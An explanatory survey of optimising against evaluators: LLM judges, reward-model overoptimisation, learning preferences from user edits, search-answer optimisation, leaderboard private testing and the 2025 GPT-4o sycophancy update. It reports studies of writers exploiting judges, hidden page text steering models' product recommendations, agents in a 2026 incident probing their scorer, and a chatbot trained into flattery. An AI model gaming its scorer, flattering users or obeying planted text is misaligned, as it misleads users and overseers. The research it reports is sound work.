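*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trains language models as judges that compare two stories and name the better one. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to measure quality. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to match the reference judge's verdicts. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

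Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before answering with judges that answered immediately. At every size, the judges that reasoned first matched the reference judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train language models to write stories. In seven of eight matched settings, the model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge.

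In one pair of runs, the judge and the writer each had 4 billion parameters. The writer's Elo rating, which puts wins and losses in pairwise comparisons on a single scale, peaked at 961 with the judge that answered immediately. With the reasoning judge, it rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf version of the reasoning judge finished higher, at 542, although that version had matched the reference judge on only 60.0% of the fixed pairs, compared with 83.2% after training.

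This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the reference judge was itself a model that answered immediately, from the same Qwen3 family. Judges built the same way may share its errors, which would raise their writers' ratings. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The decline from 803 to 501 is harder to dismiss because it compares one writer with its own earlier versions under the same reference judge. It shows that overoptimisation also affects judges that write out their reasoning, and that high accuracy on a fixed set of stories doesn't prevent it.

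### Ranking systems and choosing answers

A judge model can rank whole systems well. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared ten models' results on a range of benchmarks with ratings based on people's votes. The two benchmarks that correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.95 and 0.85, both use a language model to rate chat answers. Two competition-maths benchmarks had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30.

A judge can rank systems more reliably than it can choose between two answers, because its errors on individual answers can cancel out when averaged. Suppose system A's answers are always 0.1 points better than system B's, and the judge's score for each answer includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On a single prompt, the judge scores A's answer higher about 53% of the time. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, the difference between the systems has a standard error of 0.02, so the judge will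 almost certainly rank A first. A producer who uses the judge to pick between two drafts has only one comparison. Averaging can't remove an error that always favours the same kind of text, such as longer answers.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with reference ratings on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference ratings came with the dataset, and Landesberg treats them as a proxy for quality. Across all the answers, the scores and ratings had a correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept.

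To measure how useful the judge's choices were, Landesberg calculated the recovery rate:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is an average reference rating, so 0% means the judge does no better than chance and 100% means it always picks the best answer. GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

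Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had good answers from every model and others had poor answers from every model, and GPT-5's scores often reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in its scores and 81% of the variation in the reference ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

Landesberg's figures imply that only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation came from distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each prompt its average score for that prompt, its choices between them would have been random, but the overall correlation, which is the usual check, would have risen slightly to about 0.48.

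Coarse scoring made the choices worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both answers to a prompt the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs of answers side by side, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These pairs included 500 with an obviously unhelpful answer, which raised the recovery figures. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not show. But in a stricter test, in which a judge compared every pair among four answers, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring for both judges Landesberg tried.

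GPT-5 was also less accurate when the answers were similar in quality. Among pairs that had tied when scored separately, its accuracy in direct comparison was 66.3% when the reference ratings were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Adding a deliberately bad answer for each prompt in the main test raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the original four. A team that validates its judge on a mixture of good and terrible replies will overestimate how well the judge can choose among good ones.

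A producer normally chooses among several drafts from one model, which may be more alike than answers from different models. In a pilot of this situation, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is imprecise.

### Tables with an answer key

All of these tests depend on another model's scores or on stored ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) uses a task where a program can measure quality directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite receives an image of a table and writes HTML to reproduce it. A measure called TEDS then compares the HTML with a correct version and gives a score from 0 to 1, based on how many changes would turn one into the other.

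Kim used 476 tables from company reports (the FinTabNet dataset) and 272 from a wider range of documents (OmniDocBench). After a model wrote its first version of the code for a table, the same model acted as judge. Given the image and the code, it gave a score from 0 to 100 and listed errors, then used that list to revise the code. Seven rounds of revision produced eight versions of each table, including the first. The model did not see the correct code when writing or judging.

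On FinTabNet, the average TEDS score fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. The last version was worse than the first for 41.6% of tables and better for 23.9%, and 11.8% of tables lost more than 0.10. On OmniDocBench, the average hardly changed, but 4.4% of tables lost more than 0.10.

The revisions produced some better versions, so a good judge could have helped by finding them. The table shows the average change in TEDS from the first version under different rules for choosing one of the eight versions.

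| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Highest judge score, random if tied | −0.0138 | +0.0056 |
| Random | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Best by TEDS | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

On FinTabNet, keeping the first version would have worked better than following the judge. With ties broken at random, the judge's choices barely beat random choice. They look better when ties go to the earliest version, but quality tended to fall with each revision, so that rule helps regardless of the scores. On OmniDocBench, the judge's choices recovered 20–28% of the possible improvement, close to Landesberg's figure for GPT-5.

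The judge again tied often, giving the same score to 49.1% of pairs of different versions on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench, including many pairs with clearly different TEDS scores. Finer scoring did not solve this. Judges from other model families tied much less often, but their rankings correlated with TEDS hardly at all or negatively. Comparing versions directly was no better than choosing at random. When Kim had the judge score the same outputs three times, all three scores matched in only 68.6% of cases.

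Kim traced some of the damage to a conflict over formatting. The correct code puts a section label in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge reported this as an error that obscured the table's structure, and the model changed the label into a header spanning the whole row. Readers might find the new version just as usable, but Kim did not ask anyone to rate the tables. The result therefore concerns agreement with a fixed standard that was never shown to the judge. Producers face the same problem whenever an organisation has house rules that a general-purpose judge hasn't been given.

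Kim's results on FinTabNet show a weak judge that couldn't identify the good revisions or prevent the bad ones. The decline in quality wasn't overoptimisation in the sense of the β example, because the model revised every table seven times regardless of the score, and quality fell just as much on 99 tables when Kim removed the judge's feedback and only asked for improvements. By the covariance rule, optimising for this judge's score would have had little effect on TEDS from the beginning.

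### When the score and the people part ways

An optimiser can find a judge's weaknesses without being told about them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that revised an AI agent's instructions began to match the vocabulary the judge rewarded, because this raised the score more easily than making the agent more precise. In 2025, researchers used a judge's scores to train upstream instructions. The scores rose, but neither blind human ratings nor the accuracy of the answers improved.

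A second judge would not necessarily reveal the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judge models on seven benchmarks with human ratings. On criteria with graded scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. More expensive models repeated many of the errors made by cheaper models from the same company. The gains that carried over between judges in the law-examination study could therefore come from better answers or from a preference that both judges share.

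### When the gains are real

Improvements measured by a judge can still be real. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell, so stopping early would have kept a gain in that score. Optimisation can also run for a long time without a collapse. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge that answered immediately, the writer was rated higher throughout the 460 steps with a trained judge than with an off-the-shelf one.

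Judges that agree more closely with the reference ratings also choose better answers. On a sample of 500 of Landesberg's prompts, GPT-5.2's scores correlated at 0.70 with the reference ratings among answers to the same prompt, and its recovery was 69.4%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.23 and 18.6%. Landesberg estimates that choosing the best of four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where recovery approaches 50%. Overall correlation would be a poor guide to whether a judge meets this threshold, since GPT-5 exceeded 0.4 on that measure but recovered only 21%.

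Kim's results were more favourable when the model had more room to improve. He repeated the experiment on 100 tables with five other models, using the same judge. Revision raised the average TEDS score by about 0.09 for a model whose first attempts were poor, but lowered it by about 0.06 for one that started well. For the weaker model, the judge's choices also beat random ones under every rule for breaking ties. Larger differences between versions are probably easier for a judge to detect, as they were for GPT-5. On OmniDocBench, replacing the current version only when a later one scored at least 20 points higher improved TEDS by 0.0116 on average, which was 44.5% of the possible gain. Kim chose the 20-point threshold after seeing the results, so the figure may be optimistic. Both gains were on an objective measure that the judge never saw, although the evidence from the weaker model comes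 from a single dataset.

If a program can check the answers, the score measures quality much more directly. With OPRO's best instruction for school maths problems, the model was as accurate on new problems as on those used to select the instruction. The main remaining risk is that an instruction fits the sample or the checker too closely, as when TextGrad changed a requirement for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65.

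Fewer studies ask people to confirm that the text improved. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), 15 participants compared answers to medical exam questions from two versions of a small Llama model. One version had been trained on worked examples and then with a reward, and the other had neither kind of training. In 150 comparisons, participants chose the trained version's answers more than five times as often as the other's. The worked examples alone could account for much of that preference. Participants also judged the format and the clarity of the reasoning, so their votes don't show that the trained version's answers were more often correct.

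## Where does optimising for an evaluator help?

Optimising for an evaluator helps when the evaluator's preferences are the goal. If a bank manager likes short emails without exclamation marks, a writing assistant that learns to write them has succeeded. Developers can also aim to make a judge agree with the people it stands in for, or study what a reward model rewards in order to fix it. Usually, though, a score stands in for some other goal, so a higher score can mislead.

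### Learning a user's taste from edits

People often correct an assistant's draft before they use it, and their corrections contain information about what they wanted. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which a language model turns these edits into a written description of the user's taste. Their algorithm, CIPHER, repeats the following steps for each new document:

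1. It finds the most similar past documents, up to five, and looks up the preference it recorded for each.
2. A language model combines these preferences into one description, such as "brief, with bullet points".
3. The assistant writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are minimal, CIPHER records the same description for the new document. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits and records the answer.

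The first step accounts for people who write formally to a colleague and casually to a friend. When the team learned a single description for all documents, summaries needed more editing than with no learning at all.

GPT-4 played the user in the main tests, with hidden preferences for each type of document. The table shows the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

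| Assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Told the user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. These reductions were 37% and 78% of what the assistant could have achieved if it had known the true preferences.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues propose that users could read and correct CIPHER's description of their preferences, but the simulated user only edited drafts. Three people also edited 20 outputs, some from CIPHER and some from the assistant that knew the true preferences, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's. The researchers gave them the preferences to apply, and no outputs came from an assistant with no information about those preferences, so this doesn't measure how much editing CIPHER would save a real user.

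#### Descriptions or examples?

A successor called PROSE, described in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), tries to make the descriptions more precise. It starts from texts that the user wrote alone, because a draft influences the person who edits it. PROSE writes its own version of a text from the current description, compares it with the user's version and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's earlier texts don't support.

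On a scale where an assistant that knows nothing about the user scores 0 and one that knows the user's true preferences scores 100, CIPHER scored 40 and PROSE 73. GPT-4o played the user and a language model judged how well the text matched the preferences, so the 33-point gain doesn't show that users would make fewer edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue against measuring edits because two drafts written from the same description can differ widely in wording.

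Showing the model the user's past texts instead of a description scored 84 on the same scale, and using both scored 88, so the description must have missed something in the examples. But the description is short enough for the user to read and correct, and a prompt that uses it needs about a tenth as many tokens as one with the past texts.

Another option is to train the model on the edits directly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that each edit supplies a text to imitate, a comparison in which the edited version is preferred to the original, and a penalty to minimise. Methods that combined these kinds of feedback did better with simulated users than methods that used only one. But with this approach, the user has no description to correct.

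#### Do real users edit less?

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested simplified versions of these methods on people. Each participant revised ten summaries to suit either busy managers or children watching television. One assistant saw the participant's past edits, another kept a written list of preferences, and a third learned nothing. With simulated participants, the first two assistants outperformed the third after a single edit.

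With 30 people, the assistant that saw past edits didn't improve significantly. The assistant with the written list did improve significantly, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to have only cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect that its slow loading drove away the more committed participants, and they conclude that neither method helped. They left out CIPHER's search for similar documents and excluded more than half of those who completed the study, so the result is weak evidence against the full method. It does show that improvements measured with simulated users may not carry over to people.

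The simulated participants had more extreme and more consistent styles, which made them easier to learn from. The written preferences could be accurate but useless. For example, one was a correct statement that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but it included no lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter.

An assistant that minimises edits may learn to write what its user will tolerate, because few edits don't necessarily mean that the user is happy with a draft. Participants' ratings of the summaries had a correlation of only −0.32 with the amount of editing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people were asked to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, and their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026)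 found that editing AI drafts took somewhat less effort than writing alone.

#### Corrections in words

When a user says "clean temporary files before finishing", there is much less to infer about what they want. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such corrections into rules, decides which tasks each rule applies to, and revises the rules when the user changes their mind. Where possible, the system also writes a check that can reject an action or prompt a revision.

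The checks matter because a model can ignore a preference in its prompt. In a test based on real coding sessions, six models followed 31.6% of the applicable preferences with no rules and 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt. Rules with explicit conditions and checks raised this to 70.1%.

Zhou and colleagues then had simulated users correct three models during one set of tasks and tested the models on new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, TellOnce broke the users' preferences 19.3 to 42.3 percentage points less often than the strongest rival, with similar success at the tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the rate was 39.2% for TellOnce and 81.5% for the rival. These figures measure broken preferences rather than edits, so they can't be compared with CIPHER's savings.

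### Fitting a judge to its raters

The same kind of search can bring a judge closer to human ratings, as when Nubank used GEPA to rewrite its judge's instructions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) does this for ChatInvent, an AI assistant that helps AstraZeneca's chemists design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts scored ChatInvent's answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity and staying within its scope. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the same answers.

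Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers measured agreement as 1 minus the gap between the judge's score and the experts' majority score, averaged over all scores. They used 20 questions to improve the judge and kept 10 for the test. The optimiser did not change the judge's instructions, but added expert-scored examples to the prompt. Eight of these examples remain in the final version. Agreement on the 10 test questions rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

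Ten questions with four scores each give 40 scores, so the gain amounts to five half-point steps towards the experts. The clearest evidence of improvement would be if five questions each moved one step closer and none moved away. Even then, if the examples had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all five would move in the same direction about 6% of the time. If six questions improved and one got worse, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The result makes the method worth testing on more questions, but it can't establish how large the benefit is or whether it would appear in another ten questions.

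The experts also disagreed with each other. Depending on the expert, between 1 and 13 of the 30 answers fell short on scope. On completeness, the judge was stricter than most experts in all seven cases where it differed from the majority. In four of these, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a required column. In two of those four, an expert noted the same omission but still called the answer complete. Fitting the judge to those ratings would teach it to overlook the missing column, which is an improvement only if the chemists don't need the column.

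Granqvist and colleagues used the improved judge on the other 70 questions. ChatInvent had called the right tools for 90% of them, but the judge rated only 43% of the answers complete. The team read the judge's explanations and found that ChatInvent often ran its tools correctly but left the results out of its reply. The finding gave the developers a specific fault to fix, and it didn't depend on the small gain in agreement.

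#### When the cases change

A judge that fits earlier conversations may fit later ones badly. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) therefore treat optimisation as ongoing maintenance. Their system compares the judge's scores with human ones as new cases arrive, determines when to update the judge's prompt, and selects the cases and optimiser to use. They tested it on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, which people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of scores.

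One optimiser rewrote only the scoring rubric. In one set of streams with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, its error was 58% lower than that of a judge with a fixed prompt just before the shift, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower by the end, after two more updates. This pattern suggests that the rubric had become too specialised for the earlier conversations, although Kleinkop and colleagues caution that they haven't established the cause. A method that rewrote the instructions and then selected examples was still 21% better than the fixed-prompt judge just after the shift.

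Updating the rubric whenever recent errors grew too large, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 in the best case, but required more frequent updates. The system also received a human score for every turn immediately. A company would rarely have these scores, since it would use a judge to avoid collecting so many.

Some ways of improving a judge don't require fitting it to human ratings. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, asked judges to find the best of four answers on RewardBench 2. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, and adding one sentence about what to look for in that type of question raised it to 83.6%. The best result for any model was 85.8%. Part of the gain came from breaking ties, which the test counts as errors. Averaging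 alone cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. A team with only 30 labelled answers might do better to try these methods first and save all its labels for testing.

### Auditing a reward model before training

Developers can most easily fix a reward model before they train a language model on its scores. A written account of what the reward model favours, such as one of ARGO's rubrics, gives them specific flaws to look for. Suppose an account of the bank's reward model includes "prefers replies that name a cause for the delay". The developers could write pairs of replies in which one gives the true cause and the other invents one. If the reward model scores both replies alike, the developers can find the comparisons that raters made without the courier's record, ask for new ratings with the record in view, and train a new reward model. They would then repeat the test before training the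 bank's agent on the new model's scores.

Movva et al. and Bharadwaj et al. both changed what a reward model favoured by altering its training comparisons, which is evidence for part of this process. But a language model trained on the repaired reward model's scores could still find other flaws.

Editing the account instead of the data is more speculative. Nobody has yet reliably shown that deleting a criterion such as "confident tone" from a rubric has the intended effect on a language model trained with the edited rubric. The judge might still favour confident answers without being told to, or the flaw could be a preference that the account misses.

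### What separates these uses from gaming?

Gaming an evaluator and legitimately optimising for it both produce text that scores well, so the score can't distinguish them. It helps to ask whether the evaluator knows about the optimisation, can correct the preferences the system has inferred, and would endorse the result on reflection. If the evaluator is a model, these questions apply to the people whose judgement it stands in for.

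People who know that a producer is optimising for their approval can refuse or read more carefully. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that developers should get explicit consent before inferring a user's preferences, because the inference could invade the user's privacy.

A correction has to reach what the system uses to write the next text. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that save users' claims in notes and rely on them later. For one agent, taking a claim back in conversation reduced failures on later questions in the same domain from 36.3% to 33.6%, while editing the notes reduced them to 30.3%. Even after two rounds of editing, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. A page where users can view their preferences is therefore not enough unless editing it also changes the assistant's behaviour.

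Reflection matters because people approve of things they would reject if they had more time or information. A rater might prefer the reply that invents a failed delivery until someone shows them the courier's record. Developers can test this condition by giving evaluators the missing facts and asking them to choose again. Even a personal assistant can fail this test, for example if a tired user stops correcting its flattery and the assistant learns that flattery is welcome.

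#### The student and the essay scorer

Suppose a student keeps revising an essay until its score stops rising on an automated scorer that predicts teachers' marks. The first draft gets 4 out of 6. Adding evidence for an unsupported claim raises the score to 5, and so does replacing plain words with longer ones. If the teacher provided the scorer and marks the final essay personally, both revisions meet the first two conditions, because the teacher knows about the scorer and can overrule it. Only the added evidence is likely to meet the third, because a teacher who compared the drafts would probably think the longer words made the essay no better, or made it worse.

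The case is harder if every revision improves the essay. In a practice assignment, the teacher may be delighted because the student has learned which claims need evidence. In an exam meant to show what students can do alone, the teacher could object to the same revisions because the scorer helped find the weaknesses. The teacher's approval therefore has to cover both the essay and how the student produced it.

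If the scorer also awards the final mark, the second condition is in doubt as well, because a teacher may never read the essay and notice the longer words. The student can still apply the third condition by asking what each change does for a reader. The student could easily tell the teacher what the added evidence does. If the only reason for a change is that it raised the score, the student has no good reason to think the teacher would approve.

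## Where does optimising for an evaluator do harm?

Optimising for an evaluator does little damage when a student adds longer words to raise an essay score, but it can do more when strangers rely on the score or when one producer's gain is another's loss. Researchers and companies have documented both of these situations in web search, AI leaderboards, chatbots and hiring, and much of the harm falls on people who took no part in the optimisation.

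| Setting | Evaluator | Producer | Signal | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search answers | The model that writes the answer | Owners of websites | Citations in the answer | Rival sites, and readers if the cited material is false |
| Leaderboards | Visitors who vote | AI developers | A public score | Developers who test fewer versions, and people who choose a model by its rank |
| Chatbot approval | Users | OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Users who rely on the replies |
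| Job applications | A screening model | Applicants and their writing tools | A score or a place on a shortlist | Applicants with other tools or none, and employers who miss better candidates |

### Pages rewritten for search answers

Services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answer searches with text that a language model writes from several web pages, citing some of them. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting a page so that these answers cite it more often or more prominently. The page is an input to the answering model, which is the evaluator. The model gives the site owner no score, but the owner can count citations. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) surveys 45 studies of the practice, most from between November 2023 and July 2026.

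The paper that gave the field its name, by Aggarwal and colleagues, supplied GPT-3.5-turbo with the top five Google results for each query and asked it for an answer. The researchers then rewrote one of the five pages and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to earlier passages. The five pages' shares always add up to 100%. Martinez reports these averages for the rewritten page:

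| Change to the page | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Add quotations | 27.2% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%. The claim that GEO raises visibility "by up to 40%" comes from this result, and people often repeat it as if it applied to ChatGPT in general. Since the shares have a fixed total, the other four pages lost the 7.9 points, an average of about 2 each.

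#### Information or presentation?

Genuine quotations, statistics and citations add information to a page, while more fluent prose changes only the presentation. In this experiment, the fluent rewrite gained as much as the one that cited sources, so the results don't show that the model rewarded information over style.

A later study ran 252,000 trials with six language models and varied 18 features of the documents. The strongest influences on which document the model cited first were its relevance to the query and its position among the documents supplied. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while formatting changes alone had weak effects. Martinez rates the support for facts that a model can easily extract, such as figures and definitions, as moderate to strong, for fluency as weak to moderate, and for an authoritative tone as weak and unstable.

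A bank that adds the true price of a replacement card to its website helps both itself and its customers. But Aggarwal and colleagues did not strictly require the added statistics to be true, and a model may cite an invented figure as readily as a real one. The invented figure then harms the reader, and the citation offers limited protection. In a 2023 study of four answer services, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in their answers.

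Some text goes further and tries to steer the model's recommendation. In one experiment, such text raised the rate at which commercial systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages, and the systems have changed since, but a shopper would have had no reason to suspect the advice. Martinez proposes that, regardless of how many citations a page gains, legitimate rewriting should keep the facts intact, use verifiable evidence, contain no hidden instructions to the model and disclose its commercial purpose.

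#### Weak evidence outside the laboratory

Most rewriting methods fail when researchers test them more widely. C-SEO Bench tested 54 combinations of method and subject area on about 1,900 queries. Only three produced a significant gain in the main experiment, and none of those was in question answering. Without a correction for the number of tests, one to three significant gains would be unsurprising even if no method worked. The gains also shrank as more sites adopted the same method. If all five pages in an answer improve equally, their average share is still 20%, so the site owners gain nothing overall. Readers benefit only if the rewrites add something true and useful.

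Another weakness is that most experiments give the page directly to the model, whereas a real page must first turn up in the service's own search. Suppose a service retrieves a page for 10% of relevant searches and cites it in 20% of those answers, so that the page appears in 2% of answers overall. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 28%, which is the well-known 40% gain, but lowers the retrieval rate to 7%, the page appears in slightly fewer answers than before, 1.96%.

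In SAGEO Arena, a test environment that includes the search step, optimising the body text lowered a page's presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and its final citations by 6% across 171,003 documents.

The evidence that citations bring visitors is weaker still. On one website, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owner changed some pages, but visits to the unchanged pages had already risen 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo check gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance remains a plausible explanation. Martinez found no technique with a stable effect on visits across services and over time. GEO may therefore also harm site owners who pay for rewriting that doesn't work.

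### The best of 27 models

On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own prompt, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each AI model a public score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about 2 million votes and found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names. The developers could see the scores before choosing which version to release. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 such versions and Meta, shortly before releasing Llama 4, tested 27. The conference version of the paper adds that a provider with 27 private versions went on to publish one that ranked second.

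A developer who compares several versions of a model and releases the one that voters score highest is using best-of-n selection, with whole models in place of drafts. Choosing among many options by score is a form of optimisation, even if the developer never studies what the voters reward. If voters like lists and one version writes more of them, the developer may release that version for its higher score.

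METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the AI agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked.

#### Luck and real differences

Selection also makes the winner's score too high. Each score is the model's true standing with voters plus an error from the limited number of votes. Suppose a developer submits identical versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the higher of two scores will be about 6 points above the true value, and the highest of 27 about 20 points above.

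Singh and colleagues tested this on the site. They submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical models' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since two scores with errors of that size would differ by about 12 points on average. But as the researchers argued, a developer who is allowed to publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

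The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues describe the gain in their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the scores vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

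A rough calculation supports a figure of about that size for the part that comes from luck. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. Votes cast after the release would correct this error, so LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough of these votes had come in.

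New votes don't remove a real difference in how much voters like the versions. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the goal is to please voters, but less so if people read the ranking as a measure of general ability, because the winning version may be better only at the short chats that visitors vote on.

A training experiment gives some support to this concern. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment shows that a model can specialise in this kind of prompt, but not how much it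 would rise in a ranking based on people's votes.

#### Who could take part?

How much private testing harms rival developers depends on whether they could do it too. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could pick from several private versions while the other submitted only one. The researchers observed no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could run them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit versions if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose, and LMArena has a reputation to protect.

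People who use the ranking to choose a model lose information in either case. The site first replied to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that this leaves the main problem in place, because a developer can test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. A reader who sees a single score can't tell whether it came from one attempt or 27.

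### When users rewarded flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, according to a definition quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

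OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of two reward signals can reverse the direction in which training pushes a model, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point higher than an agreeable one, while users' ratings favour the agreeable reply by 1.5 points. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and users' ratings have 30%, the candid reply leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points. If the weights are equal, the agreeable reply leads by 0.25 points.

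OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says that changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data may each have contributed. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the button ratings without a version of the update that left them out.

#### Why the tests missed it

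OpenAI reports that its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good before it released the update, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

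The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures for such tests, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to training. A model that has learned to earn approval will look better on a test that counts approval, whatever else has changed. The expert testers' doubts were more independent evidence, although harder to quantify.

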